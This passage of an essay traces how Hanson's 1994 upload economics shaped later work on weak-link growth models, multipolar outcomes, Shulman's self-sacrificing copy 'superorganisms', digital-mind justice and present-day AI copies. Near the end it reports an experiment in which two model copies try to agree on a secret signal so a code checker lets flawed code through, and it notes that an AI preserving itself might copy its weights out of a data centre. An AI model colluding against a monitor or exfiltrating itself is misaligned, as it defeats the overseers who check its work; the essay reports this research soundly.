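Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give bottlenecks much more weight. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Hanson's model has a σ of 1 between jobs. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so every task is a "weak link" that can hold back the whole economy. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of output, total output rises by this factor:

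(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If machines became infinitely good at all the cognitive work that people do, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18% with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, and by 50% with a σ of 0.5. The gain becomes infinite as σ approaches 1. Hanson's model therefore rules out weak links by assumption.

Jones and Tonetti simulate future growth under two assumptions about automation. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which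 Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

Their draft is preliminary, and the historical estimates behind it are shaky. They asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each period, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

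In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the approach but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation may come sooner than even the fast scenario assumes. Jones (2026), by contrast, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may hasten its dangers, since breaking one link can do great damage. An AI superhuman only at programming might add little to output, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system.

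A single job that machines can't do affects wages very differently depending on the model. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that humans still do one essential physical task and that σ is 1, as in Hanson's model. Labour's share of income then stays fixed, so wages rise with output. If σ is 0.3 instead, the people who do the last human tasks eventually receive almost all income, because everything else has become practically free.

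| Model | Work only humans do | Growth in the long run | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | None | 45% a year | Halve every two years |
| Hanson | Jobs that keep 5% of output | 31% a year | Rise with output |
| Restrepo | At most supplementary work | Same as compute | Level off |
| Jones and Tonetti | Some essential tasks | Falls to 0.5% a year | Take almost all income |
| Jones and Tonetti, at the computer industry's speed | None | Becomes infinite before 2060 | Take a share that falls to zero |

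Weak links matter less for uploads than for AI built from scratch. AI has so far taken over tasks unevenly, writing programs long before it could rewire a house, and the tasks it can't do are weak links that may hold back the rest for decades. An upload of an electrician, given a good enough robot body, could do everything the electrician does. With a few hundred well-chosen uploads, the economy could automate nearly all its weak links at about the same time. The remaining bottlenecks would be land, materials and energy, which appear in Hanson's model only as exponents that add up to less than one.

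## What did later work on multipolar outcomes and digital minds take from these debates?

Hanson's 1994 article reached later writers mainly through people who had known the Extropians. Nick Bostrom had posted on the list, and Hanson and Yudkowsky both argued there years before they shared a blog. Carl Shulman joined the discussion later and cited the article. These writers accepted Hanson's claims that copying minds would be cheap and that wages would fall, but they disputed much of what he expected to follow. Hanson had described a multipolar outcome, a future in which many minds or their owners compete and none is in control. Later writers asked whether such a world would stay multipolar and whether it would contain anything of value.

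### Would selection leave anyone to benefit?

The clearest link between Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) and the Extropians is Bostrom himself, who was discussing personal identity with list member Wei Dai in 1998. Like Hanson, he considered minds that can copy themselves, which makes natural selection work quickly. He then described two ways selection could remove everything people care about while the economy kept growing.

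In one scenario, uploads learn to separate their minds into parts that can be replaced. An upload who is slow at arithmetic hires a calculating module, then a better memory and a better planner, because rivals who do so win the contracts. If modules that feel nothing can do every job more cheaply than a conscious mind, the conscious uploads go bankrupt, and eventually nobody in the economy experiences anything.

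In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggested that humour, art and dancing helped our ancestors partly by displaying health and intelligence, which are hard to fake. An employer who can inspect an upload's software, or test a thousand copies of it, does not need such displays.

Bostrom's first scenario is set after the upload era that Hanson described in 1994. Hanson had mentioned that people might learn to merge distinct copies or split off "partials" of minds, but he thought the upload era would then be over and that anything after it was hard to forecast. Bostrom's second scenario could happen within that era. Hanson expected selection to keep any pleasure that gave a net competitive advantage. Bostrom in effect replies that these pleasures need not include the ones that make life good.

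The first scenario depends on whether efficient modules would be unconscious, which nobody knows how to test. Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement doesn't help, because it concerns parts that do exactly what the neurons did, and these modules would do the work differently.

Bostrom thought that the only remedy might be a "singleton", meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a world government or a very powerful AI, and it could tax or subsidise ways of life so that the good ones survived. It would have to cover the whole world because any region that opted out could outgrow the rest. The same problem made Hanson doubt James Hughes's minimum wage for uploads, while Bostrom saw it as a reason to want global coordination.

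### One winner or many?

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from less capable than its programmers to far more capable than anyone within weeks or even hours. The first project to do this would have no serious rivals. Hanson expected many projects to stay roughly level, because firms buy, copy and steal one another's improvements.

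Hanson used emulations as his test case, since he understood them best. In his post "Emulations Go Foom", he described investors racing to build the first one. The exclusive right to sell an emulation that cost less than most human workers would be worth trillions of dollars. He accepted that the change would be extremely fast and might make one team very rich. But other teams would be close to finishing their own emulations, so he doubted that the leader would end up with everything.

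Shulman argued in a guest post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", that the first project to emulate human brains could emulate its own best engineers and set the copies to work on better emulations before it sold any. If the nearest rival were six months behind and the emulated engineers thought 100 times as fast as humans, they would have 50 years of thinking time before the rival caught up. They would still have to wait for factories and physical experiments, which wouldn't speed up with them.

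In Hanson's wage argument, contract lawyers compete wages down to subsistence only if there are too many willing uploads to conspire. A project that owned every upload could set their price and decide whether to allow selection among them. Hanson had therefore assumed a multipolar outcome rather than derived one. Yudkowsky had doubted such an outcome since his argument with den Otter, when he reasoned that only one upload could end up in control.

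Several companies now sell AI models of similar ability, which fits Hanson's expectation better than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky's claim was about AI that no longer needs human researchers, and these companies still employ thousands of them, so their competition doesn't test it.

### Copies that would die for one another

Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms provides the clearest evidence of influence. It cites Hanson's article for the claim that wages would fall and for the comparison between deleting a copy and forgetting a night out. It also cites the debate between Hanson and James Hughes on whether copies would keep their values, and Bostrom's 2004 paper on what competition might destroy.

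The main economic advantage of a superorganism, Shulman's word for a group of self-sacrificing copies, is that its members don't mind being deleted. People work much better at some times than at others, so the group stores an emulation's state when she is at her best. For each short task, it starts a copy from that state and deletes the copy when the task is done.

For example, suppose a person works usefully for eight hours a day at an average of 60% of her best rate, which is equivalent to 4.8 hours of her best work. A computer that runs a fresh copy of her every hour does 24 hours of her best work a day, or five times as much, but it also deletes 8,760 copies a year. In Hanson's article, a copy faces "eviction" when a risky venture fails, whereas here every copy dies as a routine part of production.

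The group can improve its workers in the same way. It teaches thousands of copies by different methods, tests them, keeps the best as the template for the next round and deletes the rest. To get workers it can trust, it tests copies of one stored state in staged situations until it knows their loyalties. It then uses each copy only briefly, before experience can change that copy. At least for short jobs, this addresses Hanson's expectation that members of a million-copy family would try to become different from one another.

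Shulman's argument did not require everyone to hold the pattern view. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. He also had an argument for people who care only about their own future. Suppose Anna is about to become Beth and Clara, and cares equally about both. If Beth and Clara care only about themselves, they may waste what Anna leaves them on fighting each other. Anna therefore has a reason to change herself before the copying so that her copies will care about each other.

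Shared values would also help a family keep its prices up, because each member would refrain from making more copies even if no central authority, contract or court stopped her.

Later work departed most from Hanson's 1994 account on the subject of war. Hanson had seen no clear military implications in uploads beyond the general risks of a fast transition. He wrote that soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death, but that this only made military labour cheaper and had little bearing on whether attack was easier than defence. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. A 90% chance of dying would deter ordinary people from attacking, but a superorganism would see the loss of 90% of its members as recoverable. If its economy doubled every two weeks, it would regain its old numbers in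 about seven weeks.

That somewhat overstates the case, because retaliation would destroy computers and factories as well as copies. Any third power could easily defeat a superorganism with only a tenth of its hardware left. A superorganism might still be harder to deter than a human government, since its soldiers and leaders would not fear for their own lives.

Yet Shulman also thought that copying might provide a way to end the unlimited competition it causes in Hanson's article. Two distrustful states could police a treaty with joint teams containing copies from each side's ruling family. Each team would live inside a program that both states had inspected and could send only short, public messages, so that it could not smuggle out military secrets. Any member could raise the alarm independently. Regularly returning the whole team to its stored state would prevent it from using what it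 had learned. Enough such treaties would amount to a singleton.

### Do shared values make copies cooperate?

Hanson replied that Shulman had overrated shared values. He argued that evolution and human organisations have both produced strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones, which suggests that keeping values the same is difficult. He doubted that a mind stores its values in something like a small separate file that one could copy unchanged while the rest of the mind adapted to local conditions. He also pointed out that people with identical aims can still coordinate badly.

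Hanson's best objection concerns learning. If one copy becomes a surgeon and another a pilot, it may be hard to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single stored state either loses those skills or ends up with workers who are average at everything. Hanson expected copies of one highly trained upload to fill a range of similar jobs and to find it somewhat easier to agree, but he saw no reason for such groups to grow to cover the world.

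Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade could supply most of a superorganism's gains more cheaply. Farmers have always faced starvation if their land didn't feed them, without belonging to a superorganism. Unlike a farmer, an emulation can also agree, before she is copied, to the terms on which the copy's life will end. But by the end of the contract, the copy is not quite the person who signed it, and may have changed her mind. Hanson thought it would take less selection to find people who accept such deals peacefully than to find people devoted to a superorganism.

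In an Oxford seminar in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman 2010), Shulman applied the argument to any intelligent program that could replace human labour, not only to emulations. He compared the resulting groups to social insects.

### From the fate of humans to the claims of copies

Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combines these arguments, and Bostrom cites both Hanson and Shulman. He opens by comparing humans to horses, as Hanson had. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, humans can own property, but Bostrom thought many might still end up poor.

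He also took up Shulman's idea that copies with the same aims could reduce the cost of running large organisations. Firms and governments can grow only so large, partly because their employees have their own aims. A firm or state run by a "copy clan" without this problem could keep growing until it controlled everything. A multipolar world might therefore turn into a singleton years after machines had replaced human workers.

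Bostrom gave much more weight than Hanson to what the machines' lives would be like. *Superintelligence 18* summarises his reasoning that if AIs deserve moral consideration, their well-being might matter more than that of the relatively few humans. The AIs might live much like slaves, and employers might select the ones that like living that way.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020, published as a book chapter in 2021) turns this concern into a problem of justice. It covers digital minds of every kind, with emulations as one example. The influence had become indirect by then. The chapter does not cite the 1994 article, but it cites Hanson's growth paper for the fall in wages and *The Age of Em* for the cost of running minds faster.

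"Sharing the World with Digital Minds", by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, calls a being a super-beneficiary if it gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A digital mind could do this by needing less energy. In the paper's illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A mind could also run faster, since one that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human can have 1,000 years of experience in one year. Designers might also build minds that feel pleasure more often or more intensely than people do. The paper suggests that evolution gave people stronger pains than pleasures because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds of fire but can't gain nearly as much in the same time.

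This weakens Hanson's advice to tax uploads and give the money to displaced humans, because the copies would have as good a claim as humans to any payment. Suppose a fund pays 1,000 people $20,000 a year each, and 1,000 digital minds with equal rights then arrive and double in number every month. After a year, an equal share would be less than $5 a year, which might keep a digital mind running but would leave a human to starve.

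To protect humans, a government has to treat digital minds worse than people or restrict their freedom to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom defend restrictions by asking what limits people would accept on themselves. If anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, they argue, society would limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep. A person who could duplicate himself might have to share his vote with his duplicates. That would stop anyone from winning an election by copying himself, though the duplicates would start with a fraction of a vote each and might come to disagree with him.

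"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. If the economy became 10,000 times as large, the human share would equal everything humanity has now. At the growth rate in Hanson's paper, that would take about 20 years. The compromise resembles Hanson's "rich but marginalized lineage" for people who declined to copy themselves, but it gives a share to every human, not only to those who had saved.

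The bargain is hard to keep once humans are a tiny minority. Hanson had relied on shared laws, because a robot that broke them might be the next victim. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. This depends on designers getting the minds' values right, and Hanson had wanted to avoid relying on that. It also raises the question of whether consent counts when a mind was designed to give it. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a programmer, unlike a parent, has no natural default to leave in place and must choose some set of preferences. That is a fair reply to the charge of interference, but it doesn't show that the minds' approval is evidence that the arrangement treats them well.

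*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* identifies a confusion in Shulman and Bostrom's argument, which defines a super-beneficiary as an individual but includes rapid reproduction among the ways to produce one. A million ordinary minds may together outweigh a human, but none of them does so alone. Whether a million copies count as one super-beneficiary may depend on whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one, which a footnote in their chapter leaves open. If Lee Corbin was right that close copies are one person, the million are a single individual with enormous needs, whereas on Harvey Newstrom's view they are a million individuals with ordinary needs. Their total well-being could be the same either way, but a rule of one vote or one stipend per person would give them one on Corbin's view and a million on Newstrom's.

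### What present AI copies have in common with uploads

AI companies already run many copies of one mind-like program, though it is not a model of anybody's brain. Training produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which a company loads onto as many computers as it needs. Each new conversation starts from the same weights. They don't change while the model answers, so two conversations differ only in their text and in random choices between likely words. The 1996 comparison with starting Microsoft Word twice fits this case better than it fits uploads, since a running upload would rewrite its own program with every memory.

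AI models follow the pattern that Hanson expected of uploads, with an expensive original and cheap copies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but anyone with the file and suitable chips can start another copy in minutes. Hanson's growth model assumed that computers halved in price every two years, while Epoch AI, a research group, found in March 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance had been falling by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task. Hanson's main argument about uploads also applies unchanged to AI. In his exchange with James Hughes, he described that argument as being that uploads would cost much less than people, not that they would be more capable.

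Copies of an AI model also start with shared values, as the emulations in Shulman's superorganism did. Those emulations had to be persuaded to return to their stored state after each job. An AI model normally works this way, because each new conversation starts with the dispositions that training left in the weights. But Hanson was right that shared dispositions don't guarantee coordination.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a good example in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026). He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines, and the compiler could compile the Linux operating system's core. The project cost just under $20,000, or about $3.70 an hour per copy if all 16 had run without a break.

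The copies shared a code repository, and each chose its own next task. A copy claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name, and any other copy that tried to claim it had to choose something else. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failures to fix. When the copies turned to the Linux kernel, which is one enormous job, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's work, so sixteen copies were no better than one. Carlini solved this by using an established compiler for most of the files, chosen at random, so that each copy met different bugs.

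Newstrom predicted in 1998 that synchronised copies sharing a printer would get in each other's way. Carlini's copies were similar enough to choose the same bug even though they were not synchronised. They shared all their aims, but a rule about who owned which task still helped. The claim file is a simple property right, close to what Hanson recommended to Shulman, though the copies did not trade or bargain over the tasks.

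Experiments on hidden cooperation support the same conclusion. *Subversion via Focal Points* (Olli Järviniemi, 2025) tested whether two copies of a model could cheat a security check without communicating. One copy wrote instructions for a program that inserts flaws into code, and the other wrote instructions for a program that checks the code. To succeed, both had to choose the same secret signal, such as an odd variable name, to mark flawed code that the checker should let through. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed because the two copies picked different signals, though they sometimes agreed on one that was not obvious. Better models might agree more often, and copies that can leave each other messages don't need to guess the signal.

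Copies also don't always favour each other. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had models play a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. They told some models that they were playing against another AI and others that they were playing against themselves. Being told they were playing themselves changed how much the models contributed, and in some versions of the game they contributed less. Corbin would have expected a player who believed it was playing itself to contribute everything.

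Hanson's objection about merging skills is weaker for AI than for brains. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed that averaging the weights of several networks that started from the same model and then learned with different settings often produces a network that performs better than any of them. This works less reliably when the networks have learned very different tasks. Carlini's copies used a simpler method, pooling their knowledge without merging by keeping notes in shared files, so that each session could read what the last one had found.

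### What counts as one AI?

The Extropians disagreed about how many people two computers contained, but they could agree that an upload runs on some computer. With present AI, even the link to a particular computer is unclear. A server reads the weights from memory once and applies them to dozens of conversations at the same time. The philosopher Jonathan Birch pointed out in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that successive replies in one conversation may come from different data centres. The number of machines therefore doesn't correspond to anything a user would recognise.

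| What counts as the individual | How many there are | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One for each model | Deleting every stored file |
| A running program on a server | As many as the company starts | Shutting down the server |
| A conversation | Possibly millions | Losing its text |
| The character the model plays | One, shared by many conversations | Training a different character |

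In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argued that a user's conversation partner is best understood as something that lasts as long as a conversation thread, rather than as the model or a piece of hardware. On this view, users can copy and back up an AI, which the list only imagined doing to an upload. Editing an earlier message and continuing from there produces two conversations with a shared past, like the two branches of Newstrom's river, and saving the text makes a backup. A backup of a 100,000-word conversation takes up about five million bits, compared with the 10^17 that Merkle allowed for a brain, because the model's weights are stored separately and are the same for everyone.

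Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, warned in *The Pando Problem* (2025) against assuming that there must be one right answer to what counts as an individual. Pando is a grove of aspen in Utah that looks like about 47,000 trees but grows from a single root system. Whether it is one organism or thousands depends on whether the question is about a broken trunk or a root disease. Similarly, an AI that tries to "preserve itself" might protect its conversation, its weights or its character. These call for different actions, and only protecting its weights would give it a reason to copy a file out of the data centre.

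Corbin and Newstrom argued about uploads with a sense of self formed over a lifetime, but an AI may get its sense of self from a few lines of instructions. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Raymond Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues told models to identify with different things, such as the conversation or the weights, and found that this sometimes changed the models' behaviour as much as giving them different goals. So Corbin's question of whose future to care about has become partly a design choice. A company could make each copy of an AI indifferent to its own ending, which would make the copies easier to shut down, or make each copy identify with all the others, which would bring them closer to Shulman's superorganism.

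### No original, no past and no wage

The parts of Hanson's analysis that depend on a human original don't apply to AI models. In his example, a contract lawyer asks herself whether a copy's life would be worth living before she agrees to make one. An AI model has no human original to ask. Its developers decide how many copies to run, and any consent the model gave would come from dispositions they had trained into it.

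Selection also works differently for AI models than for emulations. Hanson's investors could search for people with suitable values, but AI developers have no such population to search, so they alter the model until it does the work willingly. That is closer to Scott Alexander's worry about employers who alter their workers' minds. Customers still choose which models to buy, and developers choose which ones to build on, but a model that "values life even when life is hard" has no advantage when nobody asks whether it wants to be copied.

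An AI also has no life before the copying. It learned from what millions of people wrote, but it didn't live through any of it. So there is no question of which copy keeps the house and the spouse, and no fear that a scan would kill the person who volunteers for it. Some of the later questions remain. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for as long as the company exists, partly out of concern for the models' possible interests. In the Extropians' terms, this is a promise to keep backups. Shulman and Bostrom had expected newer editions to replace old digital minds frequently, and thought this might wrong a mind that could have lived much longer.

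The largest economic difference is that AI copies earn no wage. The lawyer's copy keeps what she earns after paying for her hardware, while an AI copy keeps nothing, so its price depends on hardware, electricity and how much competition its owner faces. AI companies try to recover the cost of training through their prices, as Hanson expected families of uploads to do, but the AIs receive none of this income. An AI can't be deterred by a fine, refuse work that pays below a minimum, or lose its savings if property rights collapse, so Hanson's reasons for expecting uploads to keep the peace don't yet apply to it.

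*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a post on Beren Millidge's blog, describes Hanson's population explosion with AIs in place of uploads. The AIs copy themselves until they reach the limit that the energy of the Earth, the solar system or the galaxy can support, and then undergo strong selection. The post names *The Age of Em* as perhaps one of the earliest treatments of such a world, though Hanson had published the core of the argument in *Extropy* 22 years before the book. The explosion requires AIs that decide for themselves when to copy and can buy the hardware or take it. As long as companies decide when to copy AIs and whether to buy hardware for them, the number of copies depends on customer demand.
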